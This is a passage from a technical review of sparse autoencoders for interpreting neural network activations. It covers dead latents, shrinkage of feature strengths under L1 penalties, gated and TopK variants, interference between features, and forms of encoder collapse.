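AuxK also worked well on the Gemini embeddings in *Explanations that Transfer*. With 64 active latents, it cut the average number of dead latents over three runs from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216, or from 29% to 0.4%. With 128 active latents, the average fell from 1,296 to 184. Results varied widely between runs, so it is unclear which setting left fewer dead latents.

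The auxiliary loss is less reliable when very few latents can fire on each input. In *SynthSAEBench*, dead latents became more common at an L0 of 15 despite the auxiliary loss. The problem was worst in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents to each reconstruct the input. Adapting the auxiliary loss to the nested groups reduced the number of dead latents and improved the SAE.

### A target firing rate

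In January 2025, Anthropic described a way to make every latent fire from the start. Before training, the researchers run a sample of the data through the SAE and set each latent's encoder bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, where m is the number of latents. With 1 million latents, each fires on 1% of inputs, and about 10,000 fire on a typical input. This is far too many for a finished SAE, so the sparsity penalty rises from zero throughout training to reduce the number.

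The method corrects for an offset without measuring it. If the mean activation vector lowers a latent's pre-activation by 10 on every input, the chosen bias will be higher by 10. The method should also help latents whose pre-activations vary little, because the bias brings each one close enough to its threshold to fire.

The same recipe adds a small penalty for every latent that doesn't fire, which gives silent latents a gradient that pushes them towards their thresholds. The penalty's weight is only 0.000003 because nearly all latents are silent on any one input. Anthropic found the penalty "extremely helpful" against dead latents and considered the starting biases important too, but didn't publish the share of latents that died and hadn't tested every choice separately.

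### The latents AuxK can't reach

AuxK normally applies a ReLU to the dead latents before using them to reconstruct the residual, so a latent with a negative pre-activation contributes nothing and gets no gradient. AuxK can help only the dead latents that have positive pre-activations but never reach the top k.

On artificial data, Simon and colleagues found that most of those latents revived on nearly the same schedule without AuxK. AuxK mainly helped by keeping their pre-activations from falling below zero while the activations of the strongest latents shrank. It prevented almost all of these deaths up to γ = 20, where γ measures the constant offset relative to the variation across tokens, but almost none at γ = 30. It didn't speed up the learning of the decoder bias c, which latents with always-negative pre-activations need in order to revive.

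At layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, roughly 75% of latents were dead after training without AuxK. With AuxK, the share levelled off at about 25%. In the worst models, AuxK did not reduce the share below 75%.

One result that fits this account less well is that AuxK eventually left almost no latents dead on artificial data with γ = 40, though only after about 800,000 steps. In the learning-rate experiment, also at γ = 40, most latents stayed dead with AuxK at nearly every rate, so the outcome at high γ must depend on other factors too.

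*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces the ReLU in the auxiliary pass with a leaky activation, which treats positive pre-activations as before but also gives negative ones a gradient. The paper rejects softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, because its value at zero is about 0.69, so latents near the threshold would all add a constant to the reconstruction. A leaky activation removes the cause of AuxK's weakness, but a pre-activation that starts far below zero must still increase a lot before the latent becomes active.

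### Starting at the centre of the activations

A simpler approach is to remove the offset before training. Simon and colleagues do this by starting the decoder bias c at the centre of the activations, so that no latent begins with a constant shift. Without AuxK, 83% of latents on ESM3 and 98% on AlphaFold3 were dead at the start. Centring reduced these shares to almost none and less than 5%, respectively. At layer 24 of ESM3, the share of dead latents stayed near zero throughout training.

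Gao and colleagues had already used centring, as had Anthropic in 2023, but Anthropic's April 2024 recipe initialised c at zero. This inconsistency probably did little harm on models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, where γ is low and centring hardly changes the final number of dead latents.

The choice of centre can matter a great deal. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the activation vectors in a sample. On 15 of their 19 models, it was close to the ordinary mean. On the other four, a few tokens with enormous activation vectors made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the median. These were the shares of latents dead before training, at the layer of each model where the choice mattered most:

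| Model and layer | Not centred | Centred on the mean | Centred on the geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four cases, subtracting the mean was worse than doing nothing. A few extreme tokens had moved the mean away from most activations, so subtracting it gave ordinary tokens a new offset. A sample of 500 tokens was enough to compute the median.

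Centring doesn't protect latents from a strong sparsity penalty. In ReLU SAEs, it prevented deaths caused by an offset, while ghost gradients partly helped with deaths caused by the penalty during training, so the two can complement each other. For deaths caused by the optimiser, Simon and colleagues point to SparseAdam, a version of Adam that doesn't update a latent's running averages while its gradient is zero. Wang and colleagues found that it substantially reduced the number of dead latents.

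### Whitening activations that vary in few directions

Centring isn't enough for Evo1, the DNA model whose activations vary along only a few directions. PCA whitening gives every direction the same variance. It rotates the activations so that their principal directions become the axes, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. No latent is then more likely to be among the top k just because of its direction.

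After whitening, Simon and colleagues found no dead latents at the start of training in any of their models. Rescaling the original coordinates without rotating them was much less effective. On Evo1, 73% of latents were still dead after centring, and rescaling reduced this only to 49% because the coordinates were still correlated.

To decide when centring is enough, they suggest measuring the effective rank. They compute it from variances instead of standard deviations, which gives lower values than Wang and colleagues' version. They recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. This rule catches every bad case in their comparison but also gives false alarms. Of the eight layers they list below 2%, five had between 21% and 73% of latents dead after centring, but the other three had less than 3%.

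Whitening can be harmful when it isn't needed, because it changes what the SAE learns to reconstruct. After whitening, two directions count equally in the loss even if one originally had 1,000 times the variance of the other. Simon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening improved scores on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, but they also note that the high-variance directions may contain more of the structure worth finding.

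Active Subspace Initialization, which Wang and colleagues developed for attention outputs, projects each latent's starting weights onto the principal directions with the most variance, so that no latent starts out pointing where the activations barely vary. It leaves the activations and the loss unchanged. This works if many directions have comparable variance, as in attention outputs. The method uses 768 directions by default, but the problem layers that Simon and colleagues studied have effective ranks of only 3 to 31, and one or two of the 768 directions still dominate. On Evo1, the method left few latents dead only when it used one or two directions, which initially confines the whole SAE to a line or a plane.

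### Do fewer dead latents make a better dictionary?

The best evidence that they do comes from ESM3. Simon and colleagues took 187 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins, and counted how many their SAEs captured. They considered a concept captured if at least one latent predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7, where the maximum is 1. The F1 score combines the share of a latent's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

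| Latents | Concepts without centring | Concepts with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 concepts, while the uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73. The larger SAE may have had fewer working latents, since only about 1,400 of 8,192 uncentred latents were alive in a similar experiment with more active latents per input. On artificial data with known features, centring raised the average similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one from 0.38 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

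But a latent can be live without being meaningful. Simon and colleagues also used a separate protein model to score each ESM3 latent by how similar its most strongly activating inputs were. With centring, almost none of the 8,192 latents were dead, but only about 5,000 scored above zero. The other 3,000 or so fired without showing a coherent pattern on this measure.

Two other results show that the share of dead latents can fall while the SAE gets worse. Rescaling every activation vector to a standard size reduced the dead share on ESM3 from about 75% to 20%, but the SAE captured fewer concepts than with no remedy. On AlphaFold3 and Evo1, centred JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents, but they achieved this by giving up sparsity, with more than 640 latents active on each input when the target was 64.

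Another test is whether two SAEs that start from different random weights learn the same directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs for a trained language model with SAEs for one with random weights. A large share of the latents recurred between runs for the trained model, but few did for the random one. Automatically generated explanations could still score well on the random model, so a plausible explanation isn't enough to show that a revived latent represents a real feature.

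Resampling can distort this test too. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. To measure agreement, Liu matched each decoder direction in one run with the most similar direction in another and averaged the similarities. For TopK SAEs, agreement rose slowly for more than 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and levelled off at 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random directions. With resampling, it jumped to 0.888 by epoch 10 but later fell below that of the SAEs without resampling.

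Liu attributes the jump to the training process, not to structure the SAEs had learned. Both runs may have reset their dead latents towards the same badly reconstructed inputs, which would make the new directions match before either SAE had learned much from them. A comparison soon after a reset would have made resampling look like a clear success, so agreement between runs is informative only if researchers measure it long after the last reset.

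## Why do sparse autoencoders underestimate how strongly a feature is present?

The L1 penalty is one cause of feature suppression because it pushes activations down. When a latent has learned a useful direction, lowering its activation too far would hurt the reconstruction, so the activation settles below the true value. The same penalty can also kill a latent before it learns a useful direction.

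### The soft threshold

In the simplest possible case, the activation vector has a single entry x, which is the true strength of one feature. One latent with activation a reconstructs it through a decoder direction of length 1. The loss is:

(x − a)² + λa

Its slope with respect to a is −2(x − a) + λ. At the correct value, a = x, the slope is λ, so a slightly smaller activation lowers the loss. The reconstruction barely suffers, while the penalty falls in proportion. The slope reaches zero at:

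a = x − λ/2

If this is negative, the best activation is zero, because activations can't go below zero. With λ = 0.5, the penalty takes 0.25 off every activation that is large enough:

| True strength | Best activation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 100% |

Weak activations lose a larger share of their value than strong ones, and any activation below 0.25 becomes zero. Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding and know it from the Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty.

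How often the feature occurs makes no difference here. If it is present at strength x on a fraction p of inputs and absent on the rest, the average loss is p times the expression above, so its minimum is at the same place.

When several latents fire at once, each still loses λ/2 if their decoder directions are perpendicular. If two active latents have directions with cosine similarity q, setting both slopes to zero shows that each loses (λ/2)/(1 + q). At λ = 0.5, each loses 0.17 when q = 0.5 and 0.5 when q = −0.5. The amount a latent loses can therefore depend on which other latents fire with it.

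The usual summary metrics, L0 and explained variance, barely reflect this problem. Suppose an SAE for the parent and child features, "starts with S" and "snake", has the correct directions but gives activations of 0.75 instead of 1. L0 is still 0.30, because the same latents fire on the same inputs. The average squared error is 0.019 against a total variance of 0.235, so explained variance is 92%.

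### Reconstructions that are too short

Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey gave the first systematic account of the problem, which they called feature suppression, in February 2024. They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents and an L1 penalty on each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activation vectors have 512 entries. If latent activations are systematically too low, the reconstruction should be too short, so Wright and Sharkey measured the L2 ratio, which is the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the original activation vector, averaged over tokens.

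| Layer | L2 ratio after training | L2 ratio after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.977 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.948 |
| 3 | 0.845 | 0.931 |
| 4 | 0.861 | 0.923 |
| 5 | 0.868 | 0.929 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 1.001 |

The ratio was below 0.9 in every layer but the last. To repair the SAEs, Wright and Sharkey gave each latent a scaling factor between the encoder and the decoder, then trained for a while without the sparsity penalty. They froze the encoder during this training, so the same latents fired on each input as before. When they let the encoder change too, many more latents fired, because nothing kept the code sparse.

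The right-hand column shows the version that tuned the scaling factors together with the decoder. Averaged over the layers, it reduced the squared reconstruction error by 8.8%. Replacing the original activations with the reconstruction raises the language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, and this version removed 24% of that increase. Tuning only the scaling factors reduced the error by 6.0% and removed 15.6% of the perplexity increase. More training with the penalty still in place achieved 0.2% and 0.5%, so the extra training time can't account for the improvement.

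A scaling factor only partly corrects the underestimate, because the penalty subtracts a constant and no single factor can undo that subtraction at every strength. For example, if a feature appears equally often at strengths 2 and 1, and its latent's activations are 1.75 and 0.75, the best single factor is 1.17. This raises the activations to 2.05 and 0.88, so the strong one is slightly too high and the weak one is still 12% too low.

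Wright and Sharkey also checked the soft threshold against their data. Their loss divides the squared error by the 512 entries and weights the L1 penalty by 0.002, which corresponds to λ = 1.02 in the notation above. Each activation should therefore lose about 0.51, regardless of its strength or how often the latent fires. In layer 5, latents with weaker activations did need larger scaling factors, with a correlation of −0.71 between the factor and the logarithm of the strength. When they measured the added amount instead of the factor, the correlation with strength almost disappeared (−0.08), as expected if the loss is constant.

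Latents that fired more often needed larger factors, with a correlation of 0.79, although the one-latent derivation predicts no correlation with frequency. Controlling for strength only reduced the correlation to 0.65. Overlap between latents could contribute, since it changes how much each one loses, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason. The soft threshold therefore explains why activations are too low, but not exactly how low each latent's activations will be.

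### Separating whether a latent fires from how strongly

In an ordinary SAE, one number per latent decides both whether the latent fires and how much it adds to the reconstruction. The L1 penalty is useful for the first purpose and harmful for the second. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder into two paths:

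r = G(x − c) + g

m = ReLU(M(x − c) + h)

zᵢ = mᵢ if rᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here r contains the gate values, m contains the strengths, G and M are matrices, and g and h are biases. The two paths use the same encoder direction for each latent, up to a learned positive factor, so a gated SAE has only slightly more weights than an ordinary one. The training loss is:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(rᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

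The L1 penalty now applies only to the gate values. The first term gives them no gradient, because each rᵢ affects the reconstruction only through whether it is positive, and a small change rarely alters that. With the penalty alone, training would push every gate value down until no latent fired. The third term prevents this by penalizing the error when the positive gate values are used to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder. The gate values still shrink, like the activations of an ordinary SAE, but the trained SAE uses only their signs.

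The researchers needed a better measure than the L2 ratio to check whether this removes the bias, because the ratio is below 1 for almost any imperfect SAE. If no rescaling can improve the reconstructions, their average squared length equals that of the inputs minus the average squared error. If that error is 20% of the inputs' average squared length, the reconstructions are about √0.8 = 0.89 times as long as the inputs, even without a penalty. An L2 ratio below 0.9 in Pythia-70M is therefore not enough to show that the L1 penalty caused the shrinkage. The stronger evidence is that the ratio rose when Wright and Sharkey removed the penalty and kept the same latents firing.

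Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead measure the relative reconstruction bias, written ρ here because γ already stands for outlier severity:

ρ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂ · x]

E denotes the average over inputs. Multiplying every reconstruction by 1/ρ gives the lowest squared error that any single factor can achieve, so ρ is 1 if there is no overall bias and below 1 if there is shrinkage. If every reconstruction is 0.75 times the input, ρ is 0.75. An SAE can have a ρ of 1 and still get individual strengths wrong if the errors average out, as they do for the latent with activations of 2.05 and 0.88.

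On a one-layer language model and on Pythia-2.8B, gated SAEs had a ρ of about 1. Ordinary SAEs had a ρ below 1, which fell further as λ increased. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents to reconstruct activations similarly well.

The size of the bias also depends on the data. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) found a ρ of about 0.98 for SAEs trained on a chess-playing model and about 0.80 for those trained on an Othello-playing model.

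### What correcting the strengths leaves unrepaired

Correcting feature strengths explains only part of why gated SAEs reconstruct activations better than ordinary SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze all the directions in trained ordinary SAEs and learned a scale and a shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to gated SAEs. The rest of the gap must come from better encoder or decoder directions in the gated SAEs.

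Letting the third term of the loss update the decoder made gated SAEs worse, which suggests that the L1 penalty degrades the decoder's directions when it can influence them. When the researchers replaced the encoders with an iterative search for the best code on each input, the best gated decoder was only marginally better than the best ordinary one, so much of the gated SAEs' advantage seems to come from the encoder.

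*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) proposes that shrinkage may lead ReLU SAEs to learn different and less faithful features. The paper gives two possible reasons why ReLU and TopK SAEs score differently on SAEBench: this effect, and the simpler explanation that ReLU SAEs reconstruct worse overall. The frozen-direction experiment is consistent with L1 training affecting more than feature strengths, but it measured reconstruction, not whether the SAEs learned the right features.

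People did not find the gated latents much easier to understand. Raters scored each latent 0 (not interpretable), 1 (maybe) or 2 (interpretable) without knowing which kind of SAE it came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Sparsity rules without an L1 penalty

TopK removes the underestimation caused by the L1 penalty. Once a latent is among the k largest, only the reconstruction error affects its activation, so in the one-latent example the best value is a = x. A drawback is that latents that never reach the top k can die.

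The JumpReLU SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues do have a penalty, but it adds a fixed λ to the loss for each active latent, whatever its activation. In the one-latent example, the loss is λ if the latent fires at the correct strength and x² if it stays inactive. With λ = 0.5, the latent should fire whenever x is above 0.71. The penalty therefore still removes weak features, such as one with a strength of 0.2, but leaves strengths of 1 and 2 unchanged.

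JumpReLU's learned threshold also deals with a second source of underestimation. Suppose noise from other features gives a latent pre-activations of up to 0.3 when its own feature is absent. A ReLU lets these through. The encoder bias can remove them by lowering every pre-activation by 0.3, but then a true strength of 1 becomes 0.7. Scaling up the encoder weights and bias together could restore the 1, but would turn 0.5 into 0.29 and 2 into 2.43. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 blocks the noise and leaves all three strengths unchanged.

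A more gradual approach, p-annealing, keeps the ReLU but replaces the sum of the activations in the penalty with the sum of aᵖ, and lowers p from 1 towards 0 during training. With p = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, a true strength of 2 gives an activation of 1.91, compared with 1.75 under L1. As p approaches zero, the penalty approaches a count of active latents, and its shrinking effect on activations well above zero disappears. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* found that p-annealing improved ρ about as much as gating did.

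Correcting activation strengths doesn't by itself fix latents that don't fire. *Aligned Training* (2026) found that about 27% of latents were dead in SAEs for Pythia-160M with p-annealing alone. The paper treats shrinkage and a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions as separate faults. Another option is to keep L1 but reduce its weight on strongly activating latents, as Chaudhry and colleagues do, which leaves a small amount of shrinkage.

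### Testing whether the bias is gone

Gao and colleagues tested whether TopK removes the bias. They ran a trained SAE, recorded which latents fired, and, keeping the decoder fixed, searched for the activations of those latents that gave the best reconstruction. If the original activations were too low, the search should raise them. On average, it raised them for ReLU SAEs but not for TopK SAEs.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions, using SAEs with about four active latents per input:

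| SAE | Average change in activations | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The right-hand column shows that TopK activations aren't exact. Finding better activations removed almost two thirds of the TopK SAE's error, so many of the original activations were wrong. They were too high on some inputs and too low on others, by amounts that cancelled out. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the search closed only part of the reconstruction gap between ReLU and TopK, which is consistent with the evidence from gated SAEs that correcting activation strengths isn't enough.

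*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which uses SAEs to study reasoning in language models, chose TopK for this reason and says it allows the SAE to learn "precise feature strengths". The tests support a weaker claim, that TopK has no systematic downward bias for a given decoder and a given set of active latents. They don't show that each latent corresponds to one feature, and if a latent doesn't, its activation isn't the strength of any particular feature.

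Removing the penalty on large activations can even make this harder. Suppose the activation vector contains a direction at strength 1. One latent aligned with that direction can reconstruct it with an activation of 1. Two latents at 60 degrees on either side can reconstruct it equally well with activations of 1 each, because half of each contribution lies along the direction and the remaining parts cancel. If k allows both solutions, TopK penalises neither, while an L1 penalty is lower for the first because its total activation is 1 instead of 2.

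*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that this happens along the direction in which activations vary most. To test the explanation, the researchers trained TopK SAEs for GPT-2 with an L1 penalty at four strengths, including zero, using five random starts for each. The penalty made the decoder directions from different starts more similar, even in their components outside the direction of greatest variation. A small L1 penalty may therefore help determine which directions an SAE learns, even though it biases the SAE's estimates of feature strength.

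### Underestimation from interference

Even without a sparsity penalty, a latent's activation can be lower than the true strength of its feature. One cause is partial absorption, in which a more specific latent carries part of the feature. Another is interference between features that share dimensions, which Cui, Zhang and colleagues analyse in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*.

The activation vector is x = W f, where f is the list of true feature strengths and the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. There are more features than dimensions. The main theorem assumes that the features are independent and identically distributed, and that each is absent with probability S. Directions that share dimensions must form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The SAE has at least as many latents as there are features, uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder, and has no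 biases. Its loss is the reconstruction error, with no L1 term.

Under these assumptions, the theorem states that the true feature directions minimise the loss, with any spare latents set to zero. The resulting code is:

z = ReLU(Wᵀ W f)

The entries of WᵀW off the diagonal are the overlaps between features. Since they are zero or negative here, each feature that is present can only lower the pre-activations of the others. Cui and colleagues give an example with three features in two dimensions. The first feature has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second dimension:

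| Feature | True strength | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0 |

The second feature's latent fires at a fifth of the feature's true strength, which they call feature shrinking. The third feature's latent does not fire. They use "feature vanishing" only for cases where such losses remove features entirely. The order also changes, because the first feature has the largest activation even though the second is the strongest.

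The activation vector in this example is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE reconstructs it exactly. The L2 ratio and ρ are both 1, so neither reveals the problem. An L1 penalty does not contribute to the problem, so removing one would not help.

No other encoder could recover the true strengths from this vector, because true strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same two numbers. The language model's later layers can't distinguish the two cases from this vector alone either. Whether the SAE has made an error depends on what "strength" means. Its values are too low for the features in the language model's input, but correct for what remains of them in the activation vector. L1 shrinkage causes an underestimate in both senses.

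### How far the interference result reaches

The effect grows as opposite features occur together more often. Suppose each member of an opposite pair is present with probability p, independently of the other, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. A feature's average strength when present is 0.5. When its opposite is also present, the latent's average activation falls to 1/6, including inputs on which the latent does not activate. The average loss over all inputs with the feature is therefore 2p/3 of the feature's average strength, or 3% when p is 5% and 33% when p is 50%.

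This agrees with the second main result of Cui and colleagues, that an SAE can exactly recover the features as S approaches 1. Features then almost always occur alone, so they rarely interfere with each other. In experiments with artificial features, Cui and colleagues also found that as the features became sparser, fewer of them activated the same latent.

Their main theorem does not hold for their second example if the SAE has four or more latents. The example has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart and true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. An SAE whose latents point in the true directions gives the code (0.3, 0, 0), and its reconstruction misses a quarter of the squared length of the activation vector. According to the theorem, no SAE of this kind does better on average. But four latents pointing up, down, left and right satisfy all the assumptions about the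 SAE and reconstruct every vector in the plane exactly, so the true directions are not optimal.

The example with the opposite pair is unaffected, because no solution can improve on its reconstruction error of zero. The four-latent solution does not recover the three features either, despite its perfect reconstruction. It is also unclear how closely real language models resemble these arrangements. Opposite pairs and polygons appear in toy networks, and real features are unlikely to be independent.

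### Reweighting the reconstruction error

Cui and colleagues propose a remedy that changes which errors count most. With the true directions as latents, the ordinary loss on an input differs from the squared error in the feature strengths by:

(f − z)ᵀ (WᵀW − I) (f − z)

where I is the identity matrix. The difference comes from the overlaps between features. Their reweighted SAE multiplies each entry of the reconstruction error by its own weight before squaring, with smaller weights for entries in which many features overlap. Nobody can observe the overlaps in a real model, so they use variance as a stand-in and give high-variance entries more weight.

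On artificial data with 20 dimensions, the reweighted SAE recovered the true strengths better when the features were not very sparse, and it reconstructed the activation vectors about as well. Reweighting can't fix the example with the opposite pair, because the reconstruction error there is already zero in every entry and stays zero whatever the weights.

On Pythia-160M, the researchers compared TopK SAEs with and without reweighting. One language model described the inputs that activated a latent most strongly, and another used the description to predict where else the latent would activate. Reweighting made these predictions more accurate in all 12 layers, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. This is evidence that the latents became easier to describe, but the test doesn't measure whether their activations match how strongly features are present.

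### Using activations as strengths

Shrinkage matters little if you only look at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly, because subtracting a constant doesn't change their order. But it does change ratios. If true strengths of 2 and 1 shrink to 1.75 and 0.75, the first feature seems 2.3 times as strong as the second instead of twice as strong.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses such proportions. It divides each latent's average activation in an L1-trained SAE by the sum over all latents, and interprets the result as "relative feature strength". Two equally common features with true strengths of 2 and 0.5 should have shares of 80% and 20%. After soft thresholding with λ = 0.5, the shares are 87.5% and 12.5%. The paper justifies the measure as each feature's share of a limited budget. But that budget depends on the λ chosen for the SAE, so part of the difference between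 two features' shares can come from that choice.

Bal lists anomaly-detection thresholds among the uses that shrinkage affects, along with ranking features by activation and comparing strengths across inputs. If a monitoring system raises an alarm when an activation exceeds 0.5, the feature's true strength must exceed 0.75 in an SAE with λ = 0.5, and 1 in an SAE with λ = 1. A threshold chosen on one SAE can therefore miss cases on another, even if both have learned the same direction. Resetting the threshold with labelled examples corrects for the constant loss but can't recover features too weak to make the latent fire.

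Low activations also make it harder to trace how a language model produces an answer when researchers put the SAE's reconstruction into the model. They have to add back the part of the activation vector that the SAE doesn't explain as a separate error term. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* notes that this term is often among the most important contributors to the result, and nobody can interpret it as a set of features. Learning a scale and a shift for each latent can restore some of the missing strength without changing which latents fire. This correction can't separate two opposite features that have already cancelled in the activation vector.

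## What is encoder collapse?

"Encoder collapse" has no settled definition for SAEs. It can refer to at least three faults in the latent code as a whole: all activations shrink towards zero, the same few latents activate on every input, or the reconstruction suddenly fails partway through training. These faults have different causes, and an SAE can have one without the others.

Two other problems are easy to mistake for collapse. First, the activations of the network under study may vary in only a few directions, as they do in Evo1. Researchers can measure this property of the network before they train an SAE. Second, an SAE can have many dead latents while the rest work normally. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, for example, still had about 12 million live latents.

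### Activations that shrink towards zero

Under an L1 penalty, an SAE can lower its loss just by shrinking its activations, unless something limits the decoder. Suppose the encoder weights E and biases b shrink by a factor of 10, while the decoder weights D grow by the same factor. With a ReLU, every activation falls to a tenth of its value, and the decoder makes up the difference:

(10 D)(z / 10) + c = D z + c

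In the two-feature example, the parent latent has an average activation of 0.25 and the child latent 0.05, so the L1 penalty is 0.30 λ. After the rescaling it is 0.03 λ, with the same perfect reconstruction and L0. A factor of 100 would reduce it to 0.003 λ, so training can always lower the loss by rescaling further. *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (Evtimova and LeCun, 2021) describes the result as a collapse in the L1 norm of the codes. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that other smooth substitutes for counting the active latents have the same weakness.

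Small activations do no harm in themselves, since the decoder restores the scale. The harm is that the penalty stops enforcing sparsity. With a decoder direction of length 10, the loss for a single latent with activation a and true strength x becomes:

(x − 10a)² + λa

The latent's best contribution to the reconstruction, 10a, is now x − λ/20 instead of x − λ/2. With λ = 0.5, the SAE leaves out only features weaker than 0.025 instead of 0.25, so many more latents can fire on each input.

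Holding every decoder direction at length 1, the usual cure, works because the decoder can no longer compensate for smaller activations.

Another cure is to penalise large decoder weights, as in the general SAE loss that Lu and colleagues give. Suppose both decoder directions in the two-feature example have length R, the reconstruction stays perfect and λ is 0.5. With a weight penalty of strength λ₂, the two penalties together cost:

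0.15/R + 2 λ₂ R²

Increasing R lowers the first term by at most 0.15, while the second term grows without limit, so the loss is lowest at a finite length, which is 1.55 for λ₂ = 0.01 and 3.35 for λ₂ = 0.001. The decoder no longer grows indefinitely, but the effective strength of the sparsity penalty now depends on λ₂ as well as λ.

Evtimova and LeCun leave the decoder free and require each latent to vary by a minimum amount. For each latent they add a penalty proportional to:

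max(0, T − standard deviation of zᵢ)²

where T is the chosen minimum. Dividing the parent latent's activations by 10 lowers their standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.04, which becomes expensive if T is higher. Evtimova and LeCun developed this method for decoders with more than one layer, where it is unclear which weights to limit. On handwritten digits and patches of natural images, it also worked about as well as fixed lengths for ordinary one-layer decoders. Their codes came from an iterative search, which a separate encoder then learned to imitate.

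A fixed minimum standard deviation would suit language models less well, because many of their features are rare. If a latent fires at strength 1 on one token in a million, its standard deviation is only 0.001. To reach a minimum of 0.1, it would have to fire at strength 100 on that token.

TopK and the JumpReLU penalty on the number of active latents don't reward smaller activations, so neither pushes an SAE to rescale itself.

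Even with fixed decoder lengths, a penalty that is too strong can push every activation to zero. In the two-feature example, λ = 2 subtracts 1 from every activation, which leaves them all at zero. Gated SAEs rely on the extra reconstruction term in their loss to prevent this. When *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* removed this term in tests on Pythia-1B, only about two latents fired per token at every penalty strength tried, and 98% of latents were dead.

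### The same few latents on every input

If the same 64 latents fire on every input, L0 is 64, just as in a healthy TopK SAE with k = 64. Researchers can detect the failure only by measuring how often each latent fires, which is 100% of the time for those 64 and 0% for the rest.

When the set of active latents is fixed, the SAE's encoder and decoder together amount to one linear map plus a constant. The SAE can then reconstruct activations no better than principal component analysis (PCA) with 64 components, so it loses its advantage over older methods. Explained variance may still be high if the activations vary mostly in a few directions.

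Direct evidence of this failure in SAEs is thin. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* reports always-active latents in preliminary SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on Google DeepMind's forecasting model GraphCast, but gives no figures. The researchers had more success with TopK and AuxK, but SAEs with a small k took much longer to start using their unused latents, and some never used them all.

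A large constant offset in the activations can produce the same pattern at the start of training, and training can also create it. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* predicts that, without safeguards, all units may give nearly the same output, or one unit may take over. In a takeover, a unit with a slight lead gets a stronger training signal, which increases its lead.

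The paper tested this on handwritten digits with 64 units and no decoder. Without safeguards, the output of all 64 units became almost constant. The entropy of the units' responsibilities for each input, which measures how evenly they are shared, was 4.16. This is the natural logarithm of 64, the value for a perfectly even split, so no unit dominated.

Requiring each unit's output to vary left no dead units, but many units still responded alike. The root-mean-square correlation between different units was about 0.68, and a further penalty on correlations reduced it to about 0.08. The model is small and of an unusual kind, but it shows that a code can be highly redundant even with no dead units.

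### Competition over the length of the activation vector

In an ordinary SAE, a latent's pre-activation depends on both the length of the activation vector and how well the vector matches the latent's encoder direction. Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue in *Size Doesn't Matter* that this makes latents compete over the wrong quantity. Most modern language models rescale the activation vector to a standard size before each block processes it, which removes most of the information in its length. The researchers found that swapping the directions of two tokens' activation vectors changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

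Their cosine-scored SAEs use a different pre-activation:

uᵢ = s ‖x − c‖ᵖ cos(eᵢ, x − c) + bᵢ

Here, s is a learned scale, c is the decoder bias, and the cosine measures how well the directions match. If the exponent p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary score up to a constant factor. If p is 0, the score depends only on direction.

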